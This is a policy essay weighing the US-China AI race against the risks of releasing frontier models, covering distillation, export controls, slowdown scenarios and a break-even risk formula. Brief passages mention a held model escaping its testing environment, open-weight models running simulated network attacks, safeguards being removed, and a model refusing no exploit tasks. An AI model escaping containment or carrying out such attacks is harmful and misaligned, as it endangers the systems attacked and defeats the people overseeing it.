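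Chinese developers describe the same shortage. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports on a January 2026 conference in Beijing, where Justin Lin of Alibaba put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at under 20%. Tang Jie of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) warned that the gap might be widening. Yao Shunyu of Tencent thought China could catch up in that time, but he named the lack of advanced chipmaking machines as the main obstacle. These men have a reason to stress the shortage because they want more chips, but they also have investors to impress, which is a reason to play it down.

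Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, examines six common signs that China is catching up, which she calls the "but China" bundle. Three are inputs to AI development (talent, electricity and data), and three concern what happens once AI is built (commercialisation, the use of open-weight models, and diffusion, or the spread of AI through an economy). She thinks people who cite these signs often mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for the whole picture.

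Several prominent AI researchers have gone home to China to run laboratories. But Qian finds that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much, Qian finds, and can offer less computing power for experiments. SAN cites a Stanford finding that the number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017. Both findings can be true, since Qian's figure covers only researchers who had already arrived. Fewer arrivals could weaken American laboratories over many years, but would hardly change who leads during a slowdown of a few months.

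China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and SAN reports that China added more than 540 gigawatts of capacity in 2025, compared with 54 in the United States. Qian counters that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that power is of little use without chips to run on it. Cheap electricity does let China run less efficient chips, but it would matter far more if China solved its chip problem. In The Freedom Frequency's view, China would then have almost every other advantage.

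Chinese and American laboratories start from much the same, mostly Western, internet data, because Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content and Chinese companies have little incentive to share data. This limits the advantage that China supposedly gets from its surveillance system and closed internet platforms. Progress now depends more on later training with specialised data. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that this stage took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and projects that it will take 55% by late 2026. China's industry for such data is young, and its laboratories still buy some of what they need.

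The usual argument from commercialisation, open-weight use and diffusion is that America is good only at the frontier, so it would lose its one advantage by slowing down. Commercial success is weak evidence for this, since 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn. China does much better with open-weight models, which Stanford's AI institute, HAI, calls "unavoidable" in the global market. Graham Webster, a Stanford researcher, points out in Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?* that some users need a strong model they can run on their own machines without the developer's permission. China is ahead for these users, but its popularity with them does not make its models more capable than the best American one.

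### How large a lead would be enough

On a visit to Washington, Qian often heard that tighter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing AI development. When she asked how far ahead was far enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that in practice the answer is "the larger, the better". She attributes this to anxiety about losing, which makes people overreact to any evidence that confirms their fear. She warns that "get ahead first" could become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI.

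80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", which implies that a government can never accept a month's delay for safety.

Qian's criticism is less fair to Amodei, who wants the lead to be as large as possible but also says it is for pacing. Anthropic has named a target of 12 to 24 months, but it does not show that safety work would take that long or that a shorter lead would be useless. It would be better to base the target on how long the work takes. If testing and securing a new model takes four months, for example, a seven-month lead is enough.

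A lead of a few months matters more when progress is faster. According to scaling01, the length of software tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model seven months ahead can handle tasks more than three times as long (2^(7/4) ≈ 3.4).

### What China is trying to build

American fears of losing an AI race date from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Later documents show little sign of a state drive for AGI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, focuses on using AI across industries, mainly to help the economy and cope with demographic problems. It doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths for general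 artificial intelligence". The government's main planning body compares AI to electricity and the steam engine, which changed societies because so many people used them.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. But Transformer notes that Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Chinese scientists also disagree about how to build AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a state-backed institute for general AI in Beijing, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks it needs a body that can act in the physical world.

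Published plans are weak evidence about secret ones, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. But a crash programme for AGI would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory because it would need a vast number of scarce chips. Transformer finds no concerted attempt by Beijing to bring computing power under central control. Anthropic cites press reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in rented data centres in Southeast Asia, an unlikely place for a secret national project. This is good evidence about current policy, but it does not rule out a change, especially if Chinese leaders come to believe that American AI threatens them.

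China could become a more dangerous opponent by applying AI widely, without trying to reach AGI first. FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China’s Diffusion Model* describes Chinese military AI as more a contest to adopt technology than to invent it. The state steers civilian technology into the armed forces, and a study of 2,857 military AI contract notices from 2023 and 2024 found that newer suppliers were joining the traditional state-owned ones. Anthropic says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

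China's open-weight releases are hard to reconcile with a plan for exclusive control of the best AI. In *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026) offer five explanations, including low training costs, the pursuit of prestige and influence, and a wish to undermine American laboratories' revenue. Anthropic thought in May 2026 that Chinese companies were starting to keep their best models to themselves. But two months later Moonshot announced Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, and that same week President Xi Jinping committed to open source in a speech in Shanghai (ChinaTalk, *Kimi and Xi*). Observers have predicted a government crackdown on open models since January 2025, but Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the releases have continued.

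Chinese commentators doubt American motives. In the Global Times, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no American company will slow down, because each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. Li Yong, a trade researcher, calls the talk of slowing down a "face-saving excuse" for companies whose huge investments have not given them an overwhelming lead. Another researcher, Zhou Mi, thinks Americans expect other countries to treat them the way Americans would treat those countries. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, called for open and inclusive development.

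The newspaper cites the 2.7% gap as evidence that American anxiety has a real basis. Chinese state media, out of pride, and American advocates of speed, out of alarm, thus both have reasons to present China as close behind.

### Who says there is a race

Technology companies were invoking the Chinese threat in Washington by 2017. That year, according to a *New Yorker* report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook appeared before senators after a scandal over the misuse of personal data. He warned them that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to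 spend more on AI to counter China, and both won large contracts from it.

Companies then used the argument to oppose safety rules. In 2024, California considered a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to test powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website aimed at Californians, with the claim that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The firm later joined Greg Brockman of OpenAI in launching a political fund that raised more than $100 million, partly to oppose policies that they say would help China gain AI superiority. In its proposals for President Trump's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it to support requests, including looser copyright rules for training data.

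Companies also use the threat from China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic cites China in asking for tighter controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Accepting that China is a serious rival therefore does not settle which of them is right.

Transformer discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, also paid for research centres whose work shaped the Biden administration's export controls.

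This history explains why Washington hears the claim so often, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. The government tests and Epoch's index support the view that China is months behind in capability. The claim that Beijing is racing for AGI has much less independent support.

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI competition is not a race. Unlike the race to the Moon, it has no finish line. Leaders also struggle to keep their discoveries secret. OpenAI said little about how o1, its first reasoning model, worked, but the model's release in September 2024 showed that the approach succeeded, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later. They also think that being first would not secure the market, because customers can easily switch models.

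Arbel and Tokson consider two possible exceptions. A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and advanced chipmaking machines for decades, but those technologies depend on factories and practical know-how that are harder to copy. An AI system that improved itself might also extend a lead quickly. They doubt that this would last, since adding computing power has so far brought diminishing returns. They think an American lead is worth having, but that governments should still weigh AI's costs and benefits as they do for drugs, cars and power plants.

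### The case for alarm

Anthropic agrees that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, but still thinks it is vital that democracies stay ahead. Its paper describes two possible versions of 2028. In the hopeful one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, China is only a few months behind, about as far as it is now, but AI is far more powerful and China has adopted it faster in its economy, army and cyber forces.

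Even a short lead in AI may matter because, according to Anthropic, a government can field a new military capability within weeks. Mythos Preview can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to attack American infrastructure before anyone had repaired the flaws. Anthropic also expects AI to strengthen dictatorships at home. Repression has always required many people to watch and punish others, and automated surveillance could remove that limit.

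The paper's recommendations of tighter chip controls, action against distillation by Chinese laboratories and support for American AI exports would also help Anthropic's business. Other evidence supports some of its claims. Chinese executives confirm the shortage of compute. CAISI later found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more readily than American models and refused none of ten tasks in exploit development, which fits the paper's complaint about weak safeguards. The paper's urgency depends on its prediction that transformative AI will arrive by 2028, which is much less certain.

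Anthropic's paper warns that a neck-and-neck race would pressure companies to skip prudent safety measures, and Anthropic wants a lead partly to avoid that. So even if Anthropic is right about all of this, its paper is not an argument for releasing untested systems.

The open-weight models released in 2026 are a more immediate concern. Kimi K3 completed an entire simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, a task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders, so a well-protected company would be a harder target. But such attacks are becoming cheap. UK AISI estimates that a full-length run costs about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the weaker DeepSeek V4 Pro.

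Users of open-weight models can also remove the safeguards. If the present lag continues, criminals anywhere could have hacking tools as good as today's best within four to seven months, even if China never overtakes the United States. UK AISI cautions that open models may not match the latest American advances so quickly, and it advises defenders to use the time they have.

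## Whether release reduces the threat and whether safer options exist

Even if China is as dangerous a rival as Anthropic fears, releasing an American model does nothing about China directly. Advocates of speed expect it to help indirectly. Release attracts customers, their money pays for better models, and those models give the United States an economic or military advantage that keeps it safe. Any of these steps can fail. Release can also help Chinese developers, who can learn from a model that is open to customers.

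### From customers to better models

Training the next generation of models may cost tens of billions of dollars, and a company that sold nothing could not keep paying for it. Users are also valuable for reasons other than revenue. *Two Loops* (2026), from the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that China's open and cheap models are winning users around the world and helping its laboratories improve faster. American models might keep a narrow lead in capability and still lose the power to set technical standards.

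This is a good reason to have products in wide use, but a weaker reason to release the newest model before its developer has finished testing it. A company that holds a model back for six months can keep selling the previous one. It may lose some customers, but many would have trouble moving to a Chinese service. According to CFR, DeepSeek admits that it lacks the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. Users who can run a downloaded model on their own machines are easier to lose. ChinaTalk expects American laboratories to lose money in a slowdown, though not necessarily to Chinese ones.

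Anthropic has already chosen to give up some revenue to defend against copying. It expects its new defences to reduce its revenue by perhaps 5 to 7%, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

### What a better model is worth

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published on Astral Codex Ten in November 2025, divides the AI race into three layers: compute, models and applications. He argues that China accepts being a year or two behind in models and hopes to win by using them sooner in factories, robots and weapons. A slightly better American model that mostly answers customers' questions would not help much against that strategy.

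In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim also thought that people pay too much attention to the best single model. In 2025, he expected Chinese models to catch up with American ones that year, which did not happen on Epoch AI's index. But he argued that total computing capacity matters more, and the United States has far more of it. Both arguments favour using AI widely, which requires some form of release, but they don't support rushing to release the most capable model. A factory, for example, can plan its production without a model that can write cyberattacks.

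How much a lead is worth also depends on whether AI is like earlier technologies. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power. Every developed country now has it. A lead of a few months is vital only if AI is different, and people who think it is usually argue that it could provide a decisive strategic advantage.

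### Whether AI could provide a decisive advantage

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a ground war of 100 hours. It lost 292 people, and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. Aschenbrenner compares this to having military technology 20 or 30 years ahead of the enemy's, and argues that superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. The side with the lead, he says, could find the quietest submarines, sabotage missiles with tiny drones and build thousands of interceptors, which would defeat even a nuclear deterrent.

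On these figures, the present lead of seven months looks too short. If a century of progress takes ten years, each month of lead equals ten months of ordinary progress, so seven months equals about six years. A gap of 20 to 30 years would require a lead of two to three years. Aschenbrenner's answer is that progress might become so fast that a few months separate human-level systems from far stronger ones. He expects this to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same.

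Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, finds four claims in the argument that advocates of racing seldom separate:

- an AI that gives one superpower a decisive advantage is possible in principle;
- it would be good for the United States to have that advantage;
- the United States could build such an AI soon enough to justify the effort;
- trying to build it is America's best option even after its rivals react.

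The critique focuses on the third claim. Being much stronger than an opponent is often not enough to control it, as the United States learned in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq. The people of North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, have repeatedly driven off outsiders with only simple tools.

These examples bear on a different question than the Gulf War does. American forces quickly defeated Iraq's army in 2003 but then failed to build the country they wanted, and nobody has much to gain from conquering North Sentinel. If the aim is to decide the world's future, Mateusz is right that military superiority is not enough. Someone who only wants to stop China from attacking might be satisfied with disabling its weapons. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons in either war, so its defeats do not show that anyone could disable China's.

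Reaching recursive self-improvement first may not be decisive either. A reader's comment under Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* points out that a rival who starts later but improves faster will eventually be ahead. For example, if one laboratory's AI doubles in capability every three months, and a rival's starts six months later but doubles every two, the rival catches up 18 months after the leader began. Until then, the leader is never more than four times as capable. To stay ahead, the leader would have to use its early advantage to hold the rival back, perhaps by buying up chips.

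If neither country can gain a decisive advantage, both could finish the race with more dangerous weapons and no more security, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did. Mateusz also finds that advocates rarely explain what America would do with a lead that fell short of dominance. Dario Amodei, a partial exception, proposes that a coalition of democracies seek military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that support it.

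Even if Aschenbrenner is right about superintelligence, his argument supports building and guarding it rather than releasing it. He suggests that the first such systems might be decisive before anyone deploys them broadly. A government that owned one would be foolish to sell access to it, for the same reason that it does not sell warhead designs. The more decisive AI is, the less sense it makes to release the best system publicly, except to raise money for the next one.

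### How release helps China

Release helps China mainly through distillation, which lets Chinese developers train their own models on an American model's answers. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that many companies legitimately distill their own models. A developer can also target a particular skill by choosing the questions. American companies spend much more to develop those skills because they use reinforcement learning, which lets a model try a task many times and rewards its successes.

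Training a small model on a stronger model's outputs can improve it greatly. Hindustan Times reports that a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's own best model. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) finds that Chinese researchers especially want the step-by-step reasoning of leading models, which is the most expensive capability to build.

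Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee about an Anthropic report that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. In September 2026, Anthropic reported more than 180 million messages by five companies in five months. These are accusations by a competitor, and Moonshot says that Kimi K3 improved because of changes to its architecture. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, accepts that the distillation campaigns are serious. But he told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese laboratories have also made real innovations.

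Chinese laboratories benefit from American progress in other ways too. ChinaTalk calls the whole effect "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind others. A laboratory that waits a few months can copy proven methods and buy training data for perhaps a tenth of the original price. It can also learn from published work or steal secrets.

ChinaTalk estimates the effect of distillation by starting from IFP's calculation that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones. IFP thinks distillation lets Chinese laboratories recover about 6.5 of those months. That would leave a lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI measured. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft gives a rougher estimate that the gap could almost double without distillation.

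The match is encouraging, but the 6.5-month estimate depends on a few experiments, including DeepSeek's, and ChinaTalk describes the evidence as scarce. If Chinese laboratories were much better than American ones at using a limited supply of chips, they could be this close behind with less copying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* casts doubt on this, arguing that most major innovations have come from laboratories with plenty of computing power, which can run more experiments.

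Copying a rival's models can also make it harder to overtake the rival. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thinks copying Claude will narrow the gap but won't let ByteDance surpass it. Another report says he imposed the ban to avoid angering the White House. A public release therefore helps China stay close behind, but may also keep its laboratories working on copies.

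### What two kinds of slowdown would do

ChinaTalk uses these estimates to examine what would happen if the United States slowed down alone. In one scenario, the government limits laboratories' use of computing power or of AI that automates AI research, for example. In the other, laboratories keep building at full speed but hold finished models longer for testing.

ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power to shrink the American lead considerably but not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times as much computing power as the one before, so halving computing power does not halve progress. As a rough calculation, a 16-fold advantage is four doublings, and if these are worth 13 months, each is worth a little over three. Halving American computing power would remove one doubling and cut the expected lead from 13 months to about ten. If drafting still recovered half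 of the expected lead, the actual lead would be about five months. If it recovered the same 6.5 months as now, the actual lead would be about three. Cutting computing power by three-quarters would leave an actual lead of between zero and three months. This calculation assumes that every doubling is equally valuable and ignores the delay before a cut would affect the lead.

The effect of limits on automated research is harder to estimate because the gains from automation may compound. If a ban halved the speed of American progress for a year while China kept its pace, the United States would lose six months, almost its whole lead. China would probably slow down somewhat too, because it would have fewer new American models to learn from. But a Chinese laboratory that succeeded in automating its own research would depend much less on American models. Some researchers at Chinese laboratories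 doubt that companies accustomed to distillation will have the infrastructure to automate research.

Holding back finished models has a smaller downside than pausing development, because development continues. Suppose an American laboratory finishes a model in month 0, and China would match it seven months after an immediate release. The effect of a six-month hold depends on how much China needs access to the model to match it.

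| Case | Month of US release | Month China matches it | Actual lead | Lead between public models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate release | 0 | 7 | 7 months | 7 months |
| Six-month hold, China depends on access | 6 | 13 | 13 months | 7 months |
| Six-month hold, China doesn't need access | 6 | 7 | 7 months | 1 month |

The real situation is probably between the last two rows. In both, the hold does not shrink the actual lead as long as the laboratory can keep paying for its research. But if China doesn't need access, customers would see a Chinese model almost as good as the newest American one, and American companies would lose sales. Defenders would also have only a month with the new model before criminals could download something similar, unless they had access to the new model during the hold.

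A hold would also keep the laboratory's most capable model on its servers for six more months, during which spies could steal it or it could escape its testing environment. Capabilities would keep growing during the hold, so ChinaTalk does not count it as pacing.

Stopping distillation would complicate both scenarios. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. Hiding the reasoning also protects programming skills less well than mathematics, because customers have to receive the code and can see the steps the model takes. If the defences work, the American lead should grow towards 13 months, leaving more time to spend on safety. But Chinese progress would then depend less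 on American releases, so an American slowdown would slow China less. An advocate of slowing down therefore cannot count the same six months both as a gain from blocking distillation and as a reason China would slow too.

### Using a lead for safety

Aschenbrenner also argues that a large lead makes caution possible. With a two-year lead, the United States could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were under control, or move much of its computing power into alignment research. With a two-month lead, he thinks, it would have "no margin at all for safety" and would rush ahead for fear of China. This is one of the better arguments for staying ahead, but it holds only if the leader would use the lead to slow down.

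A project begun to counter a rival may continue after the threat has faded. By late 1944 the Alsos mission had found that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, yet the Manhattan Project continued at full speed, with Japan as the new target. AI companies have, in effect, given up small parts of their lead through delays. American laboratories often keep their best models internal for months, though they may also use them for research during that time. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how to release Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 safely, even as the new Chinese model GLM-5.2 won praise in Silicon Valley and raised questions about how quickly China would close the gap. OpenAI's training pauses that year came after security incidents.

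Politicians have not promised to use a lead for testing, and Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, found nobody in Washington who could say how large the lead had to be. The argument would be more convincing if a government said beforehand how large a lead it would need, how many months it would then spend on testing, and which tests it would run.

### What safety rules would cost

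The rules that legislatures have debated would barely reduce America's lead over China. Alexander looked at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal, which mostly require large developers to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic abilities and report dangerous results. He started from the budgets of two nonprofits that test models, METR at about $5 million a year and Apollo Research at about $15 million, and allowed $25 million for a company to do similar work. He thought training GPT-6 might cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI laboratories told him that staff, complexity and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. He added another 1% for future rules on outside audits and chip tracking. With costs 2% higher, an American company that could have trained a model ten times larger than China's best could still train one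 9.8 times larger.

Alexander equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. On a logarithmic scale, the drop from 10 times to 9.8 would shorten that lead by three to six days. He contrasts this with chip sales, citing an IFP projection that large exports to China could shrink an American advantage of about 30 times to 1.7, which on the same scale would shorten the lead by 15 to 30 months. Yet some of the people who oppose safety rules because of China, including David Sacks, have also opposed strict export controls.

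Strange Loop Canon objects that a rule's direct burden is often the smallest part of its total burden. Facebook's legal department employs about 2,000 of its 80,000 people, but it also slows down the other 78,000. Rules also tend to grow, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the 2001 attacks. China's apparent lack of interest in superintelligence, which makes a short delay look safe, could change quickly.

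Alexander had already multiplied his first estimate by ten to allow for such friction, and the Facebook example does not show how much more he should have added. Even if the total were 20% instead of 2%, the loss would be one to two months, which is enough to matter in a close race but much less than the loss from selling China the chips. The objection that rules expand over time is harder to answer, because Alexander's estimate covers only the modest rules under discussion, not a mandatory six-month hold or a cap on computing power.

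He also thinks safety rules might increase the American lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they protect their models' weights, and measures that keep an AI from escaping a data centre also make it harder for spies to enter. Strange Loop Canon replies that companies already guard their weights closely, and that theft does not seem to explain much of China's progress so far.

### Less risky ways to reduce the threat

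Much of the immediate danger from Chinese models is cyberattack, and defenders can prepare for it without a public release. If a new model can find flaws in software, its developer can give it first to the people who repair that software. OpenAI did roughly this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers gets the full cyber capabilities. In UK AISI's tests, open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking skills, which suggests how long the defenders' head start might last. Giving more trusted users access protects more hospitals and power companies but is harder to police. ChinaTalk describes a grey market that resells access to Claude in China through foreign intermediaries, so developers would have to know who their users are, not just where they connect from.

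Better security against theft protects a lead, however it was gained, without adding release risk. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that weak security made it trivial for China to infiltrate American laboratories, and warned that China could steal a finished model that automates AI research. In that case, the American laboratories' speed would have helped China. A government that cares about its lead has no good reason to neglect security, although security would not slow Chinese laboratories that make their own discoveries.

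Export controls target China's biggest constraint, its shortage of computing power. On 19 November 2026, a US Commerce Department rule extended them to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Signs of an effect appeared within weeks. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* reports that Zhipu missed its November target for GLM-5.5, partly because of defences against distillation, and that the new rule could push the release into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Chinese models could fall nine months behind, up from three to six.

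The reports of delay rely on anonymous sources, and Moonshot's figure is a worst-case forecast. The rule's effect will also vary. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) quotes Chan as saying that the defences against distillation will hurt sooner, by slowing updates. Chan says limits on rented chips will matter more for the large training runs behind new flagship models. Paul Triolo, a consultant, says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres than other developers do. He calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's chips can support long training runs.

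*The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (Castro, 2026) argues that the controls are creating a stronger competitor because they persuaded Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and build software for its chips. Castro heads a think tank that has corporate supporters, but Huawei executives have also acknowledged the effect. Alexander replies that China wants to be self-sufficient in any case and would use American chips while it developed its own. The disagreement is partly about timing. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China won't be able to make enough of its own chips to matter by 2027. If the dangerous period comes in the next few years, delaying China may be worth a stronger Huawei later, but Castro's objection carries more weight if the contest lasts for decades.

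All these options leave both countries building more capable systems. An agreement with China could reduce the danger from both the rival and the technology, which is why the campaign group Pause AI asks for an international pause under an enforced treaty. Aschenbrenner thinks this is fanciful. He argues that any government that took superintelligence seriously enough to sign would also see that it could win everything by breaking the agreement and racing ahead. The temptation to cheat is greatest if a lead of a few months is decisive and violations are hard to detect. Alexander notes that tags on chips, which would let governments track where the chips are and how they are used, could reveal smuggling and help to monitor a pause. Tags would not cover older chips or those that China makes itself, so a treaty would also need inspections of large data centres. The inspections would only have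 to catch projects large enough to overtake the other side before it could respond.

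## How to weigh the threat against the risk of release

Even if a threat is real and nothing safer would remove it, a government still has to decide how much danger from the technology it will accept in exchange. It can use a short calculation to see what the answer depends on. Because most of the inputs are guesses, the calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree than for deciding what to do.

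### The break-even formula

A rival may release the technology, so the threat and a disaster caused by the technology are both possible whatever the government decides. Its decision only changes how likely each one is.

- s is the chance of the threatened loss if the government withholds the technology, and s' is the chance if it releases it. L is the size of that loss.
- r₀ is the chance of a technology disaster if the government withholds, and r is the chance if it releases. D is the size of the disaster.
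- B is the ordinary benefit of release, such as better medicine or higher incomes.

Multiplying each loss by its chance gives the expected loss. This is sL + r₀D for withholding and s'L + rD − B for releasing. Releasing is better when

(r − r₀)D < (s − s')L + B.

The left side is the extra danger from the technology, and the right side is what the release gains. Setting the two sides equal and solving for r gives the break-even risk:

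r* = r₀ + ((s − s')L + B) / D.

Suppose a rival has a 20% chance of causing a loss of 50 units if the government withholds, and a 10% chance if it releases. A technology disaster would cost 100 units, and there is a 3% chance of one even if the government holds back. Leaving ordinary benefits out,

r* = 0.03 + ((0.20 − 0.10) × 50 + 0) / 100 = 0.08.

At 8%, both choices have an expected loss of 13 units. Withholding costs 10 from the threat and 3 from the technology, and releasing costs 5 and 8. The government should release if it thinks the chance of a disaster would be lower than that. (These numbers are purely illustrative. Researchers have used real data to work out similar thresholds for vaccinating against smallpox before an attack.)

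If better intelligence halves both estimates of the threat, to 10% and 5%, the break-even risk drops to 5.5%, and a release with a 6% chance of disaster no longer looks acceptable. A rival that is less dangerous than people feared is also less likely to build the technology and lose control of it. If r₀ halves as well, to 1.5%, the break-even risk is only 4%. Part of the 6% may also have come from the rival, but even if r falls by the same 1.5 points, to 4.5%, it still exceeds the break-even risk. Exaggerating the danger from a rival therefore makes release look better by inflating both the estimated threat and the baseline risk r₀.

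A release can also provoke the rival. If it raised the chance of the threatened loss from 20% to 25%, the break-even risk of a technology disaster would be 0.5%, well below the 3% risk without a release. The release would then make sense only if it made such a disaster much less likely or had large ordinary benefits.

### Releasing now or after a year

The government could also release the technology later. Suppose a year of testing would cut the chance that it causes a disaster from 6% to 4% but give the rival time to become slightly more dangerous.

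| Choice | Chance of threatened loss | Chance of technology disaster | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 20% | 3% | 13 |
| Release now | 10% | 6% | 11 |
| Release after a year | 12% | 4% | 10 |

Waiting a year is the best option, and releasing now is better than withholding. The delay increases the expected loss from the threat by one unit but reduces the expected loss from the technology by two. If the rival could use the year to get much further ahead, raising the chance of the threatened loss to 16%, the total expected loss from waiting would be 12 units and the government should release now. (A full comparison would also count the ordinary benefits lost during the year.) An advocate of immediate release therefore needs evidence about what the rival could do in that year.

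Testing can be worth the wait even if it doesn't make the technology any safer. Suppose the government thinks the chance of disaster after release is equally likely to be 4% or 12%. The average is 8%, so on the original numbers releasing and withholding both have an expected loss of 13 units. If a year of testing would reveal the true figure, the government could release the system at 4%, with an expected loss of 10 units, and withhold it at 12%, with an expected loss of 13. Averaged over the two possibilities, its expected loss would be 11.5 units. This assumes a perfect test and a government that would withhold a system that failed it.

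Economists have reached a similar conclusion with more elaborate models. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who show that gradual adoption of a powerful technology can be best for society if its harms are uncertain and its adopters do not bear all of them.

### Unknown probabilities and losses that are hard to compare

In the example, the break-even risk depends heavily on how much the release would reduce the threat. It is 4% if the reduction is two percentage points and 13% if the reduction is 20 points. Because nobody can measure the reduction, an advocate can easily choose a number that gives the answer they want.

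The formula can still expose inconsistent claims. Suppose an official says that a 20% chance of disaster is acceptable. With the other numbers unchanged, the release would have to cut the chance of the threatened loss by 34 percentage points. The chance of that loss is only 20% to begin with, so the official must think either that the threat is much more likely or that losing to the rival is nearly as bad as the disaster.

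The second possibility raises the question of how much worse one outcome is than the other, which data cannot answer. In a race for advanced AI, L might stand for domination by a hostile state and D for human extinction. If they are equally bad, the break-even risk in the example is 13%. If extinction is a thousand times worse, the break-even risk is barely above the 3% baseline. People who agree on every probability can therefore reach opposite decisions. Extinction is worse partly because it is permanent, while domination may end one day, but this doesn't determine how much worse it is.

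### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

American physicists faced this comparison in 1942, when Edward Teller suggested that an atomic explosion might set the air on fire. Enough heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse and release more heat, and the reaction might spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, who headed the bomb project's Chicago laboratory. Hans Bethe, another physicist on the project, said in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and would not have bothered to go. Nautilus' *The day Oppenheimer feared he might blow up the world* reports that Bethe had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

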